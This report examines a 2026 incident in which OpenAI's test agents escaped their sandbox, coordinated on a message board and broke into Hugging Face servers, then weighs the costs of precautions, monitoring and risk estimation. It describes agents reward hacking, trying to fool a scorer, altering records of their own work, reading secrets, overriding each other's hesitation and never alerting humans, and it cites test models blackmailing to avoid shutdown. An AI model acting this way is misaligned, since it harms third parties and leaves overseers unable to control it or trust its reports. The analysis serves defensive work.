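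On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and correctly identified the message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. The test continued until 4 July, when the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' access to it and rebuilt it, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July.

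Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, they then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Many of the agents coordinating the attack stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some other process shut them down. The attack had therefore already weakened considerably when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

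Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems. The staff began stopping the tests, and on 20 July they connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. It found no effect on its customers' data.

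### Why the agents kept going

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that each require an agent to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. None of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, or 22 per cent. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

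OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. Some were allowed to work far longer than agents in its public products. Persistence is usually desirable in an agent, but here it meant that agents with no permitted way forward had several days to look for unpermitted ones.

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Some also tried to alter the records of their own work. Early accounts, such as SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, had described the attack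 as the theft of an answer key.

OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had, so the attack did nothing for their scores. Knowing how a test is scored therefore isn't enough for an operator to predict how an agent will try to cheat, because the agent acts on what it has inferred about the scoring, which may be wrong.

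Training had probably encouraged this behavior. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes one agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in this way increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. This fits Anthropic's experiment with tasks that a model could pass by cheating, although neither company has shown that such rewards alone would produce an attack on this scale.

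### What OpenAI had assumed

OpenAI had assumed that the sandbox would contain the agents. It kept each agent in its own container, but every agent could reach the shared service, which had its own internet connection. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) points out that browser makers have long assumed that attackers will eventually escape the browser's sandbox. Horatau argues that OpenAI put models trained to find weaknesses into an environment that it only believed was isolated.

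The company had also assumed that agents with separate tasks would work separately. It trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it now believes that they learned to cooperate even in settings without the tool. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They divided the work, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others.

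Cooperation can greatly increase the number of agents that escape a sandbox. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a way out. If they work alone, about five will escape. If any agent that finds a way out tells the others, all 1,000 can escape as long as one succeeds, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. A company that tested its agents one at a time would measure 0.5 per cent in both cases.

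Another assumption was that internal tests needed fewer safeguards than public products. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking, as Anthropic and AISI did in their tests. But OpenAI's tests also ran without the automatic review of risky actions, the monitoring of models' written reasoning, or the instructions that models receive in its products.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with software and instructions that OpenAI already used in a public product. The technical report calls the experiments preliminary, and even a hundredfold reduction can leave many incidents if a company runs enough agents. If one run in ten had been harmful before, one in 1,000 would be harmful afterwards, and 30,000 runs would still include about 30 harmful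 ones. Even one might be too many if the agents could share what they found.

The result is not a good reason to rely on written rules as a barrier, because the agents already had instructions to use only the specified weakness and discussed this rule at length while looking for ways round it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt. That makes it hard for outsiders to tell which part of the production set-up made the difference.

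The SANS article argues for keeping the incident in proportion, because the test measured the most the models could do, not how they normally behave in public products. This is a fair point about the products, but the test still affected Hugging Face's real servers. A company that removes safeguards from a model to measure its full ability needs stronger barriers around that model than around the ones it sells.

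Finally, OpenAI had assumed that early warnings would reach the people responsible. One team saw the board in May, and in June the staff on call understood what the agents were doing. SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026), reporting on a talk by two OpenAI researchers on 5 August, says that the company shut the board down immediately after discovering it in early July. But the technical report, published three weeks later, says that the leaders handling the July crash did not know about the board or grasp how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI's summary describes the loss of the messages as a side effect of the rebuild.

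OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, using what it had learned about this incident, so they may do worse on new kinds of misconduct. Earlier notice would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the alert on 27 June, two weeks earlier, did not prevent the break-in.

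### The agents that declined

Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another agent vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner and ask for access, and the agent that proposed it dropped the idea.

More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues describe only one that stayed out altogether on ethical grounds. Many others wrote that the attack was outside their task and then carried on, sometimes because other agents were taking part. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It then treated the message as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority to grant it.

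No agent told a human, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only between three and six agents that had considered it. Some had reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to do it. An operator can easily fix the second problem by giving agents somewhere to report trouble, along with a way to abandon a task. Anthropic's replays suggest that models will abandon a task if they have a working way to do so. It is much less clear whether they would report one another, so an operator shouldn't rely on such reports to detect trouble.

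Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running the same model had joined the attack. They caught it making errors and sometimes adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying. They did not catch it lying, but they could not rule that out. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's half-joking name for the result, a "slop-vestigation". The broad findings are probably sound, since OpenAI's own investigation agrees with them and the researchers checked many of the quotations by hand, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

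### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI's technical report concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". The company's new design assumes that any single task, service or machine may be compromised, even through an unknown flaw. It requires high-risk code to run in a virtual machine. It also sets separate network limits for the sandbox and for the wider group of computers around it, so an agent that gets past one set should still face the other. OpenAI also wants to stop agents, and any service they take over, from changing their own network limits.

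The controls also have to be independent of one another, so that one break-in can't weaken several at once. OpenAI came close to such a failure on 19 July, when its agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A tool of that kind had just raised the alarm. OpenAI now plans to protect the controls separately.

A barrier that works now may develop a gap later, because engineers keep changing the systems around it. OpenAI is therefore building tools that regularly attack its barriers using its own models, and it is adding decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them. Monitoring of models' reasoning is now compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with access to tools.

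The most useful change for other operators may be the simplest, a 30-minute deadline for responding to the most severe alerts. If staff can't establish by then that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the staff on call apparently needed a reason to stop the test.

The rule would have helped in June only if someone had classed the alert as severe, and the people who saw it did not think it was. OpenAI is therefore also defining which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. It is specifying who may pause an activity and who must approve a restart. These rules would fit on one page, so a small company could write them too.

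Thirty minutes is reasonably fast for an attack that developed over several days. The new message board carried nearly 1,200 messages in its first three hours, or about 200 every half hour, but a pause at that stage would still have come long before the break-in. Thirty minutes would be far too slow to stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS. OpenAI is working on software that ends a test when nobody responds, and it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically.

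OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. It paused some of its research while it made these changes. Much of the redesign was unfinished in August, and the technical report describes what the new controls should do but does not yet show how well they withstand an attack.

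### Neglected security or misalignment?

Many security professionals think the case shows neglected security basics rather than a rogue AI. Horatau calls it a major operational failure and expects most medium-sized organisations to recognise the same faults in their own systems. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Aviv Nahum of Above Security attributes this incident and Anthropic's to "preventable security mistakes", not "autonomous rebellion". In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, recalls an agent straying outside a colleague's home network in 2019 and says the AI companies' fear-mongering is causing "a collective eye roll" among practitioners.

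Old security advice would have prevented much of the incident. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 about shared mechanisms. Many of OpenAI's agents also used the same login for the shared service, so the service could not distinguish between them. The attack on Hugging Face would very probably not have happened if the agents had had nowhere to leave messages, or if someone had stopped the test on 27 June.

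On 19 July a different OpenAI model found a key and some code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. The failure was in detection, which is harder to fix than careless clean-up. OpenAI's timeline dates the theft of the key to 13 July, a week after the clean-up that followed the first compromise, when nobody at the company knew that there was anything new to clean up. Horatau therefore goes a little too far in blaming that clean-up.

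OpenAI accepts that its security failed but says its models were also misaligned. It identifies four patterns in their behaviour: reward hacking, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt one another's goals. The evidence for misalignment is strong, because the gap in the sandbox explains how the agents could leave but not why nearly all those active on the board joined an attack that many of them had described as out of bounds.

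Part of the disagreement is about the word "rogue". Scientific American quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, as saying the agent wasn't "really running amok". Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Both remarks are compatible with misalignment, which doesn't require a wish to do damage.

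People also disagree about how much responsibility to assign to the models. One expert told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that switching off safeguards was "a human decision", while Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said the hack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen from a language model in cyber operations. Live Science sensibly concludes that the case shows both considerable autonomy and failed security. Blaming failed security also suits companies that sell better sandboxes, while emphasizing autonomy may suit an AI developer, which may find an unprecedentedly capable model less embarrassing than a login shared among its agents.

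The distinction makes little difference to an operator designing its precautions. Few operators can retrain a vendor's model, but they can control the security around it. Antani recommends treating agents like insider threats, with limited permissions and a record of everything they do. OpenAI's technical report likewise says that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication are as vital as ever.

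In early July, OpenAI responded to the agents' escape as it might have to an ordinary intrusion, by closing the known routes, revoking the agents' access and rebuilding the service. It then restarted the tests with the same kind of agents, the same unsolvable tasks and no better way to give up, and the agents got out again within about a day. Closing the routes was necessary, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for new ones.

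Cotra similarly told Axios that relying on stronger test environments alone is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will keep looking for gaps. She wants the industry to agree on enforced standards so that models no longer have a motive to cheat. An operator can't set those standards, but it can retest its barriers whenever it adopts a more capable model.

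An operator can also change the conditions that led an agent to look for a way around its restrictions, without first determining what the agent wanted. Suppose one of the hypothetical software company's agents lacks permission to read a test database and uses a colleague's key to get in. Revoking the key ends that access, but if the company assigns the same task the next morning, still without the permission, the agent will probably look for another key. Before restarting the agent, the company should either grant the permission or change the task, and tell the agent how to stop and ask for help. It should then recreate the situation in a sandbox with a decoy key and check whether the agent takes it.

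## What the precautions cost

OpenAI's redesign after the Hugging Face incident was expensive. Few operators will need anything on that scale, but a small company's precautions also take engineers' time and computing power, delay work, make its AI systems less useful and cause false alarms. Most of the published figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have unusually capable agents to contain and choose what to disclose.

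### Engineering time

In April 2026, before it knew of any break-ins by its models, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also moved some researchers from model training to safeguards and stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers spent two to three months on this, their work totaled about 25 to 38 person-years.

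Anthropic took these precautions partly to contain Claude and partly to protect its models from theft. Its engineers cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, and they blocked outgoing traffic from the company's computing clusters by default. A company could have good reasons to do both even if it ran no AI agents.

The hypothetical software company needs much less. Moving a backup key takes an afternoon, and several of the other checks take a morning. Upkeep probably costs more over time, since someone has to review permissions, repeat the trials for each new model version and practise restoring the database. If that took one engineer a day a week, the company would spend a fifth of that engineer's salary on it.

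### Delay

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. Engineers then reviewed each piece of paused work to decide what could safely resume. For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned runs remained on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI said the largest was still on hold on 26 August.

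OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays" to research but doesn't quantify them. Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, as saying in August, "We are very far from everything running back to normal."

The effect on OpenAI's products is harder to measure. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and that it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It released the model 27 days later (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The delay wasn't necessarily 27 days, because these dates don't show when OpenAI would otherwise have released Astra.

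Anthropic lost time too. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, and it flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for faults such as broken set-ups or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. After the July disclosures it paused its riskier training tasks for several more weeks. Some of this time would have been well spent even if no one had worried about harmful behaviour, because broken tasks train models poorly.

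### Computing

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's activity adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing that activity uses, though the figure varies a lot with the kind of work. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing and review the whole sequence of actions. At that rate, an operator that spends $100,000 a year running its agents would pay about $20,000 more to monitor all their work.

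Most operators can use something cheaper. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, has two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict on each action it receives, and only the actions it flags go to a slower stage that reasons about them. In Anthropic's test, the filter flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, so the slower stage could skip the rest. Anthropic describes the extra computing as small, and in Claude Code on its individual and team plans it has stopped charging for it and now covers the cost itself.

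### Lost usefulness

Anthropic also found that users of auto mode on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes). If auto mode caused the whole difference, users who didn't adopt it would be shipping about a fifth fewer than they could with it.

Auto mode may not have caused the difference in pull requests, because the teams that adopted it may already have been more enthusiastic about using agents or had work better suited to agents. A count of pull requests also doesn't show how large or useful the changes were. A fairer test would assign teams to auto mode at random and compare what they delivered to customers. Auto mode is itself a precaution, so the figure is better evidence of how much constant approval requests slow work than of how much precautions in general do.

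The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because approval requests were tiring its engineers and pushing them towards switching off the checks entirely. Auto mode's check has blocked at least one action in about 10 per cent of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were harmful.

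Work that agents never attempt is harder to count. The software company's agents can't investigate a fault that appears only in real customer records, so an engineer has to do it, and no log records the hours an agent might have saved. The company could list the tasks its limits ruled out and note how long people took to do them. Without such a list, managers will tend to notice the blocked leaks and overlook the lost work, or do the opposite if they are impatient with security.

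### False alarms

A check with a low error rate can still raise mostly false alarms, because harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose ten of the software company's million yearly actions are harmful, and its check has the error rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode. It misses 17 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.4 per cent of harmless ones:

harmful actions caught = 10 × (1 − 0.17) = 8.3

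false alarms = 999,990 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000

share of alarms that are real = 8.3 ÷ (8.3 + 4,000) ≈ 0.2 per cent

About one alarm in 500 is real. If someone spends five minutes on each, the false alarms take 333 hours a year, or about two months of full-time work. That comes to 40 hours for each harmful action caught. That time may be well spent if the check stops something serious. Inside Anthropic, for example, auto mode blocked Claude from deleting training jobs that were still running on hundreds of processors.

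The person reviewing the alarms would see about eleven a day but a real one only roughly every six weeks, and could easily start assuming that the next one is false. Anthropic found that its own reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use for longer. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

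In auto mode, a person doesn't investigate most alarms, and after a false one the agent usually has to retry only once. This saves nearly all of the 333 hours, but the company may never hear about the eight harmful actions the check stopped. It could have someone read a sample of the blocked actions each week, starting with any that involved live data.

A stricter check would catch slightly more harm at a much higher price. Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone as well as for the full check, which allows a comparison for the software company:

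| | Fast filter alone | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Share of harmless actions flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions caught, out of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| False alarms a year | 85,000 | 4,000 |
| Hours a year at five minutes each | 7,083 | 333 |

The filter alone would catch one more harmful action a year, and the company would need about four full-time reviewers to handle its alarms. Even that gain is uncertain, because Anthropic measured both miss rates on the same 52 dangerous actions, and the two rates differ by about five cases.

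Giving the check fewer actions to judge would be better. Suppose the company's sandbox contains the effects of all but 20,000 actions a year, and those 20,000 include all ten harmful ones. At the same error rates, the check would raise about 80 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in eleven would be real. The false-alarm rate would probably be higher on these actions, since they look more dangerous than reading a file. But even at ten times the rate, the check would raise 800 false alarms instead of 4,000.

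### Does distrust make people work worse?

Controls can also change how people work. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied this with a game in which one player could set a minimum level of performance for another, who then chose how much to do. Most players did less when a minimum was set. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust. As the minimum rose, the earnings of the player who set it didn't steadily rise or fall.

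Controlling workers can reduce their total output. Suppose requiring at least 10 units raises a lazy worker's output from 0 to 10 but lowers a willing worker's from 25 to 15. The employer gains only if more than half the workers are lazy. Most staff are willing, so such a rule would lower total output.

The finding applies most directly to the operator's engineers who use the agents. Engineers who think the approval rules exist because managers don't trust them may review less carefully. A laboratory game played for small stakes can't show how large this effect would be in a company, or whether it would last. Managers can reduce the risk with little effort by explaining what each rule protects and dropping any that protect nothing.

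### Does distrust make models behave worse?

A sandbox can discourage a model the way a minimum discouraged Kosfeld and Falk's players only if something about the sandbox affects the model's output. Researchers have tested two ways this might happen, through the instructions the model receives and through the text it was trained on.

In *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, Hryszko (2026) ran 3,000 trials with four models, changing how the instructions described the model's relationship with people while keeping the goals and rules the same. In one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, this cut coercive responses such as blackmail from 41.5 to 19 per cent. The drop was only 7.4 percentage points when the model had no space to write out its reasoning first. The other models produced too little coercion to show such a drop. The change in wording also affected the written reasoning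 of all four models, even those that never responded coercively.

This is the most direct evidence that such wording matters, but it comes from one author, older models and artificial scenarios. It also concerns wording rather than restrictions, and an operator can take away an agent's database key without telling the agent that anyone suspects it.

Some precautions may even improve a model's behaviour. Hryszko cites a 2025 experiment by Gomez in which ten models could report a problem through a channel that someone else controlled. This cut the blackmail rate from 38.73 to 1.21 per cent. Gomez took the idea from work on insider risk among staff.

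Training text might matter more, because it shapes a model before any operator uses it. In 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the evidence for this explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about fictional AIs. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This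 shows that good examples help, but it doesn't prove that bad ones caused the blackmail.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the causal claim more directly. They trained four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch, varying only the training text about AI, and asked each version to choose between a well-behaved and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. For some scenarios, the added documents described similar situations. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

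| Training text | Scenarios similar to the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding hostile examples had a small effect on similar scenarios and none on the others. The effect didn't last through the usual further training in helpfulness and safety, after which the model trained on extra hostile text made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Removing text about AI helped more, but the filter removed neutral discussion as well as stories about evil machines, so the result can't be attributed to hostile depictions alone. Multiple-choice answers from a small model are also quite different from the actions of an agent carrying out tasks.

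Text about AI therefore seems to influence how models behave, but none of these experiments shows that a sandbox or an approval rule makes an agent behave worse. Developers have more reason than operators to act on the results, because they choose the training text and could add examples of AI behaving well. Tice and colleagues found that adding such examples lowered average scores on standard ability tests by at most four percentage points.

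Operators can still word their instructions carefully. "Use only the test database, and report here if you need anything else" gives an agent all the information it needs, and a paragraph about suspected sabotage would add nothing useful. Anthropic now advises organisations that test its models to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false, as happened in the July incidents.

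### Staff privacy

Recording what AI agents do also means recording the people who work with them. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes how OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor receives the full record of each session, including every message from the user, and assesses it within 30 minutes of the session's end. Suspicious cases then go to human reviewers, according to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026).

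Monitoring can't easily exclude users' messages, because a reviewer who sees that an agent deleted 40 files can't tell whether this was misconduct without knowing what the engineer asked for. But those messages may also show that the engineer didn't understand the code, or used the agent to draft a complaint about a manager. Engineers who expect their manager to read them may stop asking the agent basic questions, or switch to a personal account that the company can't monitor.

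The software company can reduce the intrusion by having software scan the sessions first and showing people only the parts it flags. The company should tell staff what it records, delete the messages after a fixed period, and keep the records out of performance reviews. Using the records in reviews would be especially damaging, because staff would then have good reason to avoid the monitored agents.

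### False confidence

A weak control can do harm if people take more risks because they trust it. Anthropic acknowledged that in the tests that led to its July disclosures, it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The 150 engineers had spent the spring strengthening other parts of the company, and Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, especially those in outside firms' environments. OpenAI had a tested sandbox and a system for monitoring models' reasoning, but the sandbox failed and the monitoring didn't cover the tests involved.

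If the software company installs the check that misses 17 per cent of harmful actions and nothing else changes, about a sixth as much harm gets through as before. But if managers feel reassured and give the agents so much more access and unsupervised time that harmful attempts rise sixfold, then 6 × 0.17 = 1.02 times as much harm gets through, slightly more than with no check. A sixfold rise is extreme, but some rise is likely, since Anthropic promotes auto mode partly as a way to leave agents running for hours.

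The extra autonomy may still be worth having, but the company should acknowledge that it is giving up part of the safety gain to get it. The company should also record where each control applies, so that nobody relies on a control where it is missing.

### Does suspicion wrong the model?

Some people may accept that these precautions are useful but object to them on moral grounds, because a model may deserve better treatment if it has interests of its own. Operators confine models, record everything they do and set traps for them, even when the models have done nothing wrong. Employers don't usually treat an employee this way unless the employee has given them a reason.

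Nobody has established whether models have such interests. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to treat its models as having a non-negligible chance of being conscious. Anthropic has a model welfare team and works with the non-profit Eleos AI Research to interview Claude about its preferences and well-being. The article compares this to a pastry chef asking a croissant whether it is flaky. Robert Long, who runs Eleos, agrees that a model's statements about itself call for great caution. He would still ask, because the answers could become more meaningful as models improve and because asking sets a good precedent in case an AI ever becomes conscious.

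Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, thinks this approach is a serious mistake. In an August 2025 essay excerpted in Willison (2025), he argues that developers should build AI "for people; not to be a digital person". Such an AI would avoid triggering people's empathy by not claiming to have feelings or to suffer. He considers a movement for AI citizenship a dangerous prospect. In June 2026 he said it was "really, really dangerous" for Anthropic to discuss Claude's possible consciousness in the document it uses to shape the model's behaviour (eWeek, *Microsoft AI Chief Calls Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’*, 2026).

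Suleyman's concern matters for precautions because an operator has to be willing to switch an agent off. eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is ‘Dangerous’* reports that many users were distraught when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and some compared it to losing a friend. Staff who felt that way about a misbehaving agent might hesitate to switch it off. However, the belief that models are conscious could have bad effects and still be true. If models did have interests, hiding every sign of those interests would make it harder to notice when models were being wronged.

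The objection is also much stronger against some precautions than others. Withholding the key to a customer database doesn't seem to wrong an agent. The two-person rule doesn't wrong a trustworthy officer either, although the officer agreed to the job, gets paid and can resign, none of which is true of a model. Decoy keys and tests whose stated purpose is false are harder to defend because they involve deception. An operator that takes seriously the possibility that a model has moral status could reserve them for cases where an honest test wouldn't work.

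Anthropic takes seriously the possibility that Claude has welfare and still confines and monitors it, so concern for a model's welfare doesn't have to mean weaker limits. Sometimes the same measure serves both welfare and safety. Letting an agent abandon an impossible task would be considerate if it can suffer, and is sensible regardless, because the agents that looked for a way out were the ones with no way to stop.

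## Deciding how far to go, and when to change course

The hypothetical software company knows roughly what its precautions cost. To decide which are worth having, it also has to estimate how much harm they would prevent.

### The basic calculation

The usual starting point is the loss the company should expect in an average year:

expected yearly loss = actions a year × chance of harm per action × loss per event

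*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, uses nearly the same formula to work out what an insurer should expect to pay. A precaution is worth taking only if the loss it prevents is greater than its price, the delay it causes and the work it rules out combined.

Suppose a harmful event costs the company $500,000 in repairs, legal fees and lost customers. Its coding agents take a million actions a year.

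| Chance of a harmful event per action | Events a year | Expected yearly loss | Most that a measure preventing 90% is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 million | 0.1 | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| One in a million | 1 | $500,000 | $450,000 |
| One in 100,000 | 10 | $5 million | $4.5 million |

The company can count its agents' actions, and its lawyers can probably estimate the cost of a leak to within a factor of two or three. But its guess at how often an action causes a leak could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, so the decision depends mostly on that guess.

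The company assumed earlier that one action in 100,000 is harmful, but most of those actions would cost far less than $500,000. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, separates the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure causes harm despite the controls, and the severity of that harm. If one action in 100,000 is a failure and one failure in ten causes expensive harm, then one action in a million does. An operator usually can't retrain the model to make failures rarer, but it can make expensive harm from them less likely.

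Many security teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiply the two. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) does this to sort risks into low, medium and high. The scores are convenient for sorting but too coarse for setting a budget. With an impact of 2, the three rates in the table would score 2, 4 and 6, although the expected loss rises a hundredfold.

The same risk can also look small or large depending on which event is measured. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a system can have a low chance of causing harm in one interaction but a high chance of causing some harm over a year. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm and the system takes a million actions a year, a manager who looks at single actions sees almost no risk, yet the company has a 63 per cent chance of at least one harmful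 event that year.

### Working with an unknown rate

The company can avoid estimating the rate by working out how high it would have to be for a precaution to pay for itself. Suppose an engineer costs $200,000 a year and spends one day a week maintaining a set of limits that prevents 90 per cent of the loss. The limits cost $40,000 a year:

break-even rate = $40,000 ÷ (1,000,000 × $500,000 × 0.9) ≈ one in 11 million

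Managers who disagree about the exact rate may still agree that it is higher than one in 11 million. A good record is unlikely to prove them wrong, because by the rule of three the company would need about 34 million actions without a harmful event to rule out that rate, which would take 34 years. A $1 million programme that prevented the same share of the loss would break even at about one in 450,000, and the company could rule out that rate after about 16 months of unprotected work without a harmful event. A good record can therefore give the company reason to drop an expensive precaution long before it gives reason to drop a cheap one.

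If the company does need a single figure, it shouldn't simply use the middle rate. If it considers the three rates in the table equally likely, the average expected loss is $1.85 million, over three times the figure for the middle rate, and 90 per cent of that average comes from the highest rate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends a fuller version, in which experts give estimates and state how uncertain they are, and a simulation combines these into a range of possible losses. The simulation can't correct a bias that the experts share. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* mentions one such bias, that people are generally too optimistic about their plans.

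Each further precaution has less loss left to prevent. At one in a million, a measure that removes 90 per cent of the loss reduces it from $500,000 a year to $50,000. A second measure that removes 90 per cent of the remainder is worth at most $45,000 a year, and less if the two measures tend to fail together.

### When averages mislead

The $500,000 figure is an average, and a few enormous losses can dominate an average without appearing in a company's own records. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) lists large losses from public events, including the $460 million that the trading firm Knight Capital lost in 2012 through a faulty software deployment. The paper uses these events only to check its estimates of severity, because they don't show how often an AI agent would do such damage. But if even one event in 1,000 cost $460 million and the rest cost $500,000, the average would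 be nearly $960,000.

An average also treats a loss that would close the company like a series of small ones. A one in 1,000 chance each year of losing $50 million and ten certain mishaps a year at $5,000 each both average $50,000 a year. A company with $3 million in the bank could pay for the mishaps out of its ordinary budget but wouldn't survive the large loss, so it should be willing to pay more than the average loss to avoid it, as people do when they insure their houses.

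Whether a loss can be reversed matters as much as its size. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) includes recovery in its measure of severity:

severity = magnitude × (1 − chance of detection in time × chance of repair once detected)

Suppose the company has a 95 per cent chance of noticing a deleted database in time and a 90 per cent chance of then restoring it. A deletion that would cost $500,000 if the database were never restored then costs $72,500 on average. A $500,000 leak costs the full amount however quickly the company notices it, because nobody can undo a leak. According to the paper, a capable attacker will delete logs and hinder repairs, so recovery is least likely when the damage is greatest. A company that estimates its chance of recovery from ordinary mistakes will therefore underestimate the cost of sabotage.

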